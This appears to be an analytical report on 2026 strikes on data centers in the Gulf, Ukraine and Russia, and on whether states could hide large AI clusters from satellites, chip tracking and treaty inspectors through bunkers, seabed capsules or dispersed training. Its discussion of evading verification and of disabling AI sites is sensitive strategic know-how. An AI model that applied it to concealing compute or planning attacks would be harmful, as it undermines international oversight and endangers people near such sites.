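Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it had attacked the sites to find out how they supported enemy military and intelligence work. By this account, the strike was partly a test, since any disruption to American or Israeli operations afterward would have shown that the sites mattered. An Iranian news agency then published the Guard's list of "legitimate targets", which included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

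RUSI analysts Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers it hit. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's work runs, and they can move the work between regions. The analysts suggest that Iran also wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, impose costs on American companies and disrupt daily life. Iran could do this without knowing what was on the servers, but a government trying to stop a particular AI project would need to know which building it was in.

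The same ignorance causes a legal problem. The laws of war prohibit attacking a data center that serves only civilians, but they can permit attacking one that also serves the military if the expected military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker that cannot tell what the site is doing cannot reliably make this comparison.

### The map of Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, an AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed that the map was right, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked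 during the war.

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a much larger campus, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. It is supposed to cost $30 billion and use one gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The first fifth of that capacity was due to start operating in 2026.

The map is good evidence that leaving an address out of press releases will not keep it from a hostile government. It is weaker evidence that such a government could find a site that a state had made a serious effort to hide. The UAE had announced a campus of ten square miles in Abu Dhabi, which greatly narrowed the search. Iran also had reason to watch the area around the air base closely. Iran has not explained how it found the site, and it could have learned the location from satellite images, spies or a careless contractor.

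Publishing the map also warned the UAE that it needed to protect the site. Iran apparently valued the threat more than surprise, perhaps because the threat could frighten investors without the use of drones. In October its security chief broadened the threat, saying that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed.

### From Kyiv to Russia

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites more heavily in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. The Russian Defense Ministry said Russia hit two sites run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar because they provided high-speed internet to Ukrainian forces, according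 to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026).

Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two other attacks in Kyiv, which had very different results. On September 25 Russian forces damaged a data center belonging to the company Datagroup, which said all its services continued from backup sites. The next day they hit one belonging to Cosmonova, which had to shut it down, and several television channels lost their broadcasts. Cosmonova's site may have suffered more damage, but the backup sites clearly helped Datagroup.

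Both data centers were in office buildings. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* reports that the September 25 attack killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child. The attacks also disrupted internet access for 100,000 households.

Ukraine began retaliating on October 8 with a drone strike on a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, as well as taxi, delivery and payment services and a cloud business that many other companies use. Observers were unsure at first whether Ukraine had aimed at the data center or at the neighboring workshops of a machinery manufacturer that supplies the defense industry. That evening, President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strike as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to Feoktistov (2026) in *Russia Has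 Backed Itself into a Corner*, published by the Russian investigative outlet IStories.

Drones reached Yandex's sites in Kaluga and Vladimir within the next three days. Fire Point, which made the drones used against Kaluga, said they had disabled several modules of what it called Yandex's largest data center. The company put the site's design capacity at 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The first phase of Stargate UAE would have about 16 times that capacity.

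Ukraine then attacked sites belonging to the social network VKontakte and Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, according to *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. On October 23 drones reportedly hit a tax service data center in Gorodets, east of Moscow. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes town in Russia* (2026) reports that three people were injured and that the local administration said only that "drone debris" had fallen on the town.

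| Date in 2026 | Site | Owner | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain | AWS | Regional outages, some data permanently lost |
| September 25 | Kyiv | Datagroup | Damaged, but services continued from backup sites |
| September 26 | Kyiv | Cosmonova | Shut down, television broadcasts interrupted |
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Shut down completely |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Partly disabled |
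| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Shut down completely |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank | Building damaged during construction |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte | Extent of damage not disclosed |
| October 23 | Gorodets | Federal Tax Service | Extent of damage unclear |

### Why three strikes did so much damage

More than 30 Yandex services stopped working. Russians could not order taxis, pay for purchases, check their email or use the company's voice assistant. Many banks, retailers and news sites also had outages because they kept their data on Yandex's servers. Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. After the strike on Vladimir, Yandex's apps had trouble in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan too.

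Yandex had prepared to lose only one data center. It had six main sites, and it regularly shut one down as a drill and moved the work to the other five. As an illustration, if all six were the same size and Yandex kept a sixth of its total capacity free, losing one site would leave exactly enough for normal use. Losing two would leave 80% of what customers needed, and losing three would leave 60%. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud business went into emergency mode, which one Russian analyst took to mean that it had no spare capacity left.

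The drills were inadequate because an attacker who knows the locations of several sites can make them fail in the same week, whereas sites usually fail independently in fires and power cuts. A broken radio code could similarly expose a whole missile force at once.

The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were working again by mid-November. Full repairs could take up to six months, according to the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, or years, according to some experts quoted by the Associated Press. Russia has to import much of the equipment, and because of sanctions it must pay more to sellers willing to ship through other countries.

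Yandex recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It said it could not recover the remaining 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has since begun applying backup rules to customers by default.

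Backups help less if they are all within the attacker's reach. If a company stored each file at two of its six sites, chosen at random, an attacker who destroyed three sites would wipe out a fifth of the files. Keeping three copies would reduce the loss to a twentieth. An extra copy of each file abroad would prevent any loss, and a copy abroad would protect an AI model's weights in the same way. Ukraine had stored critical government and other data in allied European countries, which limited the harm from Russian strikes. Russian law requires companies to keep citizens' data inside Russia.

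### Yandex's supercomputers

The sites in Sasovo and Vladimir housed the three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its language models. In June the machines ranked 101st, 134th and 161st on a list of the world's most powerful. They used Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model that American export restrictions and other sanctions made hard for Russia to replace.

Many people assumed that Ukraine had destroyed or badly damaged them. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, said the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because the chips would be so hard to replace.

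On October 26 Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged. It had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at separate new sites, according to *Yandex Has Placed Its Three Supercomputers at New Sites* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The digital development ministry had helped Yandex find reserve sites, according to Chernikov's *The Digital Ministry Helped Yandex Find New Sites*.

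Yandex had reasons to say this even if it was false, since it wanted to reassure its customers and would not have wanted to tell Ukraine that the attack had worked. But the claim is plausible, because a Ukrainian group that analyzes public images estimated that fire had destroyed about a third of the Sasovo data center, and the supercomputers there could have been in the rest of the building.

If Yandex is telling the truth, Ukraine reached the right buildings but missed the most valuable AI equipment in them, and Yandex moved that equipment out within 18 days of the first strike. That is far too slow to escape an attack already under way, but much faster than repairing the buildings. Ukraine would now have to find the supercomputers again before attacking them, and on October 25 it might not have known whether any had survived.

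A one-gigawatt cluster would be harder to move, because few empty buildings have enough electricity and cooling to run it. Yandex's move also interrupted any training on the machines, even if every chip survived. The company has not said how much work it lost.

In 2024 Russian state media reported that Sberbank's site in Balakovo would host the country's biggest supercomputer, due to start operating in 2027. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, says the bank said all its services were operating normally after the October 14 strike. Some Russian commentators thought this showed that Sberbank protected its data centers better than Yandex did.

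A simpler explanation for the lack of an outage is that the data center was not yet serving customers. Photographs in The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) show damage to a building still under construction. The drone attack on the city killed one person. It may have delayed the supercomputer, but there is no sign that it destroyed any of the chips Sberbank planned to use.

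### Hiding buildings that everyone could find

On October 8, the day of the first strike, Yandex blurred four of its data centers in four regions on its online maps, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Yandex Hid Data Centers in Four Russian Regions on Its Maps*. Yandex's six main sites are all in four regions, so the blurred ones presumably included the one in Kaluga, which drones hit the next day.

The company also took down a web page about its supercomputers, but Feoktistov found a copy in the Web Archive. Ukraine could have recorded all the coordinates months earlier, and blurring one map does not remove the images that other companies and foreign satellites have already taken. He also points out that information about dozens of other Russian data centers is public.

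Cloud companies have commercial reasons to reveal where they operate, because customers want to know how far away their data is and whether two copies are in different cities. After the strikes, Yandex advised its customers to rent space from three competitors. Two of them, Selectel and K2Cloud, list on their websites the cities where they have data centers. Russia had opened a non-public government registry of data centers in March, but the registry could not conceal what the companies had already advertised.

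Martin doubts that concealment can do much to protect most data centers. They are usually large buildings above ground, and a government cannot move them when it expects an attack. He contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October.

A new site may be easier to hide than one an enemy has already found. Tom's Hardware reports that Yandex has opened "secret availability zones" since the attacks. New sites can still be found, as Stargate UAE was by Iran before it opened. But Yandex's new zones may be in ordinary buildings that already had other tenants, which would give an enemy much less to look for than a new campus in the desert.

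Making a data center harder to see can also help after an attacker knows its address. In late October Russia's digital development ministry approved guidance that owners of existing data centers should make them harder to see from the air. If a drone uses a camera to select its aim point in the last seconds of flight, netting or camouflage might make it miss the part of the building that matters. They would help much less against a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates and carries enough explosive to wreck the whole hall.

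### Bunkers, backups and dispersal

The Russian guidance divides important data centers into three classes. The strictest rules apply to strategic sites, where damage could disrupt government functions for an hour or more. Owners of strategic sites still under construction should put them underground or in bunkers, and protect the power and cooling as well as the servers. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) also describes plans for a center where owners could coordinate with the military and emergency services. Some owners had already begun putting up nets to catch drones.

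The guidance calls for electronic warfare equipment and other defenses against aircraft and drones, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). But Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia has too much territory to cover and too few air defenses. Most Russian data centers are in the European part of the country, especially around Moscow and St. Petersburg. Moscow has three rings of air defense, but Ukrainian drones have got through them before.

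A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in August also gives owners a reason to spend their own money on protection, because it lets the state take over the management of poorly protected facilities.

The new measures could raise data center service prices by up to 10%. That figure probably reflects the cost of nets, jammers and reinforcement at existing sites more than the cost of new bunkers. Burying a large AI project would cost far more, as Hendrycks and his coauthors estimated, but a small bunker for tax records or government backups would be much easier to build.

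Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, is planning underground data centers and has discussed building one with the mining company Nornickel. But Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) cites a source at the company who ranked burial last among three kinds of protection, after first keeping copies of data at a backup site and then spreading computing and services among several distant places. That order makes sense for a business that mainly wants to keep its services running. Datagroup's customers in Kyiv, for example, didn't need a bunker once their services were running elsewhere.

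Other Russian companies have looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government media project. Ukraine would have to attack a third country to hit those sites. But Russia's law on citizens' data limits what companies can store abroad, and the Russian government would have less control over equipment there.

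The UAE is considering the most expensive changes. It had planned to build all five gigawatts of its AI campus on one site, but four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would now probably spread most of the capacity across the country. Officials are thinking of putting some data centers underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign includes electronic jamming and interceptors for drones and missiles, and may also include blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems.

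These plans are not final. G42 said work on the campus was proceeding as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. Even without the changes, five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion at the first phase's price of $30 billion per gigawatt.

Stargate UAE is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack. If the UAE built the other four gigawatts at eight equal sites, destroying Stargate would eliminate a fifth of the total capacity, and destroying any other site a tenth. Under the original plan, an attacker could have concentrated on a single campus.

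Wohlstetter's warning about the cost of dispersing bombers to known bases applies here, because a half-gigawatt data center would cost about $15 billion at Stargate's price. The Associated Press notes that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. The UAE would therefore gain more from dispersal if it also had good air defenses, or if Iran did not know where all the new sites were. The UAE would also be doing what states should avoid under MAIM with their most advanced AI projects.

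The redesign might also protect civilian sites, because if the UAE moved military data into the mountains, it could argue more convincingly that its other data centers served only civilians. But Iran hit the AWS sites without knowing whether they had any military use, so it might still attack civilian data centers if it wanted to damage the economy.

### Attacks on AI or on the economy

Reuters described the October strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. The targets partly support this view. Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's leading AI developers, and Ukraine hit the sites that housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers and the site that was going to house Sberbank's largest.

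But Ukraine said it was retaliating for the attacks on its own data centers, and its other targets fit that explanation better. VKontakte and the tax service are not important to Russian AI. Ukraine was also bombing refineries and online retailers' warehouses, while Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid. Data centers were among many targets whose loss would hurt the other side's economy and make civilians feel the war, and any setback to Russian AI would have been a secondary benefit for Ukraine.

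Neither side was attacking an AI project near the leading edge of the field. Sberbank puts Russian developers up to nine months behind the United States and China. Martin reports a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of three to five years and expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI race. In the Gulf, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, which was built for advanced AI, but the sites it is known to have hit in March were ordinary cloud data centers.

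A strike meant to disrupt services can succeed with less damage than one meant to halt an AI project. Ukraine could stop taxis and payments across Russia by shutting down two sites and part of a third, even if every AI chip survived. A government trying to halt a rival's AI project would have to destroy the chips or keep them switched off for a long time, and it would need to know which sites the rival could move the work to. The strikes on Yandex may have failed if judged by whether they halted its AI work.

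Ukraine and Iran used drones with small warheads. The United States or China could send heavier missiles, hit the same site repeatedly and attack the power stations around it. Equipment that survived a fire in one part of the Sasovo data center might not survive such an attack.

These wars are also weak evidence of how two nuclear powers would behave. Neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, and Iran attacked an American company's property in the Gulf instead of data centers in the United States. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter Ukraine from bombing data centers on Russian soil. But Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than four years, and Iran was already under American and Israeli bombardment when it attacked the AWS sites. A state that bombed a rival's data center in peacetime would risk starting a war, a risk that neither Ukraine nor Iran had to consider.

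## Whether a large AI data center can be hidden

A government would have great difficulty hiding an AI data center as large as those that leading projects now use. Such a site takes about two years to build, uses as much electricity as a small city and stays in one place for years. A photograph of it therefore stays useful for longer than one of a mobile missile launcher, which can reach a new hiding place within minutes. Outside researchers have located some of China's largest sites with satellite images and public records, although the owners had not tried hard to hide them. A government would have a better chance of hiding many small sites, if it could train one model across all of them.

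### Searching for a building instead of a truck

A radar satellite can detect a missile launcher on the road only if it passes overhead during the drive, which may last 20 minutes. Satellites have far longer to detect a data center under construction. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese company Huawei has one of its largest AI sites, workers started clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025.

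Suppose analysts studied one picture each month and had a 10% chance of recognizing the project each time. Over those 20 months, their chance of recognizing it would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This assumes that the monthly chances are independent. But if the owner had disguised the project as a factory, analysts who believed the disguise in the first month might go on believing it.

Analysts' findings about a data center also stay useful, since a government could attack it using a picture from last year. A state can wait until it expects an attack to send its launchers into the forest, but it has to start hiding a data center before construction begins.

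Identifying which buildings are AI data centers is harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that satellite images may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings and are unlikely to show which data centers contain AI chips. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used in data centers in 2024 went to work other than AI.

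### Heat, power and other signs

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the owner has to remove. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents produce about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat. The last two rows of the table scale the paper's figures proportionally.

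| H100-equivalents | Heat | Typical cooling equipment | Who else has similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Factories, large hospitals, cryptocurrency mines |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | About ten times as much | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
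| 1 million | 1,000 MW | About a hundred times as much | Very few sites of any kind |

The larger sites would probably use more than this. Scher and Thiergart estimate 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, and other researchers allow 150 to 200 MW to cover network switches and denser chips.

A 10 MW data center has cooling equipment that looks too big for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters, but only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 0.1 MW data center fits entirely in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive features when seen from above.

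Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW figure with an image-classification program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four small sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting small data centers.

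A government searching a whole country would also need to know how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers. If it mistook one in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms. Searchers also have to choose which images to examine, and the research group Epoch AI starts mainly from news, rumors and existing databases. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group acknowledges that this method can miss many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

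Less efficient chips make a site easier to notice. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site runs 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts an American site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each. A trailing state that relies on chips like Huawei's must therefore hide about 75% more electricity use and heat for the same compute.

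AI data centers may become easier to hide as the power needed to train a given model falls. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If both trends continued, a model that needs a 100 MW site today would need 10 MW in about a year and a half. But the leading developers would use the same improvements to train stronger models, so a secret project would still need a large site to keep up with them.

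During construction, satellites can show land clearing, new roofs and the arrival of heavy equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish AI data centers in satellite images. When images are not enough to find a site, permit documents often give a more precise address.

Electricity use is another clue, because data centers draw a high, steady load day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A foreign government would also need the utility's records to see this load. A state could avoid the public grid by generating its own power, although it would then have to hide the power plant as well.

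Thermal cameras can show whether a facility is operating. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a satellite image of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas that shows heat from individual cooling systems and substations. The mine's location was already known, so the image is better evidence that thermal cameras can check a suspected site than that they can find an unknown one.

Network traffic is of limited help in finding a large AI data center. The chips in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building, but the connection to the outside carries much less, and the owner can disconnect it.

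Chip purchases are harder to conceal because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But they have matched only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though they were looking just for large sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further work, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, since a million H100s would provide nearly as much compute as the largest known site. Governments could lower the limit by keeping chip registers.

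Other suppliers keep records too. Because data centers need many specialized components besides chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking suppliers' public statements and private documents for signs of hidden sites.

Staff may also talk. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cited people familiar with the project, which was still under construction. The managers of a secret project would choose employees more carefully, but they would still need engineers with rare skills. Foreign intelligence services could notice when well-known experts stopped publishing or changed jobs.

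Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its sites, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. Their conclusion is a judgment rather than a test result, since a successfully hidden data center would never appear in the samples researchers use to measure how well they find data centers that nobody hid.

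### How outsiders measured Huawei's site

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI explained in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* how the group had estimated the compute at Horinger. They describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings on land where villages had stood. The buildings in the north zone had few cooling towers, so the analysts concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense rows of cooling equipment.

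The analysts calculated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that these four buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment. They then looked for signs of activity. In some images the fans on the cooling towers had colored "ghosts", which meant that the blades were turning. One image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a tower, and another showed cars parked outside. Three buildings appeared to be running, and a local government notice from September suggested that the fourth was complete but not yet in use.

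Because satellite images could not show the chips, the analysts estimated their number from Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after sale and that about a quarter of the racks were empty. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the total was about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is almost four times the bottom. That range would matter a great deal to someone comparing the two countries' AI industries, but much less to an attacker, who would know which buildings to hit and could see which had the most cooling equipment.

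Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That ratio puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. After a broad search, Epoch AI found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China's largest known sites are small by American standards, but they are about eight times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find an unconcealed site.

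Huawei did not hide the Horinger data center. An official ceremony marked the start of work, and company documents described the servers. Epoch AI's ranking also omits any site that Epoch AI failed to find. Huawei's own figures show that it had sold 907,000 of the 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and about 11% of them were in use at Horinger by August. The remaining 800,000 or so, equivalent to about 610,000 H100s, were elsewhere. Most are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centers, but the sales figures do not rule out a hidden site as large as Horinger.

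China also has many data centers for analysts to sort through. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds, with a combined capacity of over 24,000 MW. They note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Analysts can evidently find individual data centers much more reliably than they can measure the industry's total capacity.

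### Under a mountain

A data center inside a mountain has no roof for a satellite to photograph. In 2018 the Chinese company Tencent began running one in tunnels it had dug into a hill in Guizhou province, with space planned for about 300,000 servers. Tencent publicized the project, so it is evidence that engineers can run many servers inside rock, but not that they could do it secretly. AI servers would also be harder to cool because, according to Cottier and Bye, they tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space.

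Removing 100 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would require pumping about 2.4 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes. The builders also have to release that heat outside the mountain, dispose of the excavated rock and bring in power. American analysts studied such features for years at Fordow.

Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from underground machinery, but only if someone places them near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country. Scher and Thiergart add that methods for detecting underground construction may not reveal its purpose. China reportedly already has thousands of miles of missile tunnels, so a foreign analyst who noticed new digging might not know whether it was for missiles, a command post or AI chips.

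Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, speculates that a large military complex near Beijing could conceal an AI data center. He found no public evidence of large computing facilities there, and adds that a government running a secret program would try to hide the evidence. That is true, but it means no failed search could disprove the theory.

Building underground would also be slow. Hendrycks and his coauthors estimated that it would take three to five times longer. At that rate, an underground version of a Horinger building, which takes about two years, would take six to ten, and its original chips would be badly out of date by then. A state could install newer chips at the end, but it would have to know their power and cooling needs years in advance.

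### On the seabed

Seawater can cool a data center and hide it from cameras. Microsoft tested a sealed steel capsule of 864 servers underwater off the Scottish islands of Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now runs commercial data center capsules off the island of Hainan.

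*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a leading model underwater. It considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 MW, or 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each. Microsoft's capsule used 0.24 MW, and nobody has verifiably operated a 2 MW capsule underwater.

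Power and cooling for an underwater data center would be manageable, since existing submarine cables carry far more electricity than it would need. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can unplug a faulty part or clean a cable, but the owner of an underwater cluster would have to raise a capsule or install enough spare equipment to work around every failure.

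A running cluster in underwater capsules would be hard to detect. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat until the warming was smaller than natural changes in temperature. A listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers, which usually means inside the owner's territorial waters. Even there, it would pick up only a hum that ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make. The deep-water layer that helped American hydrophones track Soviet submarines would not help, because the capsules would sit in shallow water.

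The construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and their shipyards have the most relevant experience with large pressure vessels. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a cluster would need. Analysts can track both the shipyards and the ships by satellite. Once the cluster was running, frequent visits by repair ships would give analysts more chances to detect it.

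Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building than underwater. Their comparison is plausible, but they studied the underwater option in detail and the alternatives only briefly. An underwater site would also be easy to damage. Attackers blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and governments had great difficulty establishing who was responsible. A state that hid its chips on the seabed could lose them without being able to prove who had destroyed them.

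### Many small sites

A state could also divide its chips among sites too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use, and would fall below the size at which Clymer's program worked. Scher and Thiergart think a government that already had the chips could probably hide each site.

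The sites would have to work together to train one model. In the usual method, groups of chips process different parts of the training data, then combine their results to update the model's weights. They do this at every step, which may take only seconds. Chips in the same building can exchange these results quickly, but chips in different cities may have to wait for them.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, and each training step takes ten seconds. Sending one full set of updates over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 minutes, so sites that exchanged updates after every step would spend almost all their time waiting. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would add only about 13% to the training time. But the copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, so the sites might need more computing to produce an equally good model.

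Companies with fast private networks have trained leading models across several data centers. Google did so with Gemini, using about 49,000 to 78,000 chips by outside estimates. Training over ordinary internet connections began on a much smaller scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s on three continents, and reported that the chips spent about 83% of the time computing.

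China may be building a network suited to this kind of training. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from the infrastructure company Introl, reports that China opened a test network linking 40 cities in December 2025 and said it could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Even if that figure is right for some tasks, it does not show that anyone has trained a leading model across those cities.

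The cost of spreading a leading project among 20 hidden sites is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government would accept an extra 30%, but they chose that number as an illustration. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, built a simulator to study the question. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has attempted.

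MIRI studied a hypothetical treaty that would require states to register any cluster with more compute than 16 H100s. A state trying to train a leading model in secret would then need tens of thousands of unregistered clusters. MIRI found that also limiting the memory in each unregistered cluster would nearly double the state's costs and make it use five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any technician might report the network.

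With only 20 sites, secrecy would still be fragile. If each site had a 5% chance of discovery, a rival would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one. The rival would then know that a secret project existed, and that alone might start a crisis. But each site would hold only a twentieth of the chips. Even if each site had a 50% chance of discovery, the rival would have about one chance in a million of finding all 20.

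Those odds assume that finding one site does not help the rival find the next. A supplier's delivery list or an employee who had worked on the network could expose all the sites at once. The connections between the sites could also expose them. MIRI expects that inspectors at one site might find evidence linking it to the others.

### What still protects a site after an enemy finds it

Rock can protect chips even when an attacker has the exact coordinates, but it is less good at protecting the work the chips are doing. A missile in a tunnel has to come out only once to be useful, while a data center needs power and cooling continuously. An attacker could bomb the power lines and cooling outlets to stop a training run without reaching the chips. The owner would keep the hardware and the saved copies of the model, and could resume training after repairing the damage, unless the attacker kept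 attacking.

Dispersal can protect a project even when the attacker knows where every site is. If all 100,000 chips are at one site, a single successful attack can end the project. If they are split evenly among 20 sites and the attacker destroys five, the remaining 75,000 chips would take a third longer to finish the same training run. The attacker might also lack the weapons or the political will to strike all 20. Russian and Emirati officials have such benefits in mind when they consider bunkers and extra sites as protection against enemies that have already found some of their data centers.

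An attacker with plenty of missiles would have the advantage. At Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, a site with 5,000 would cost about $400 million, far more than the missiles needed to wreck it. The attacker could also cut the cables between the sites, which would leave the chips intact but stop them from training together until crews repaired the cables.

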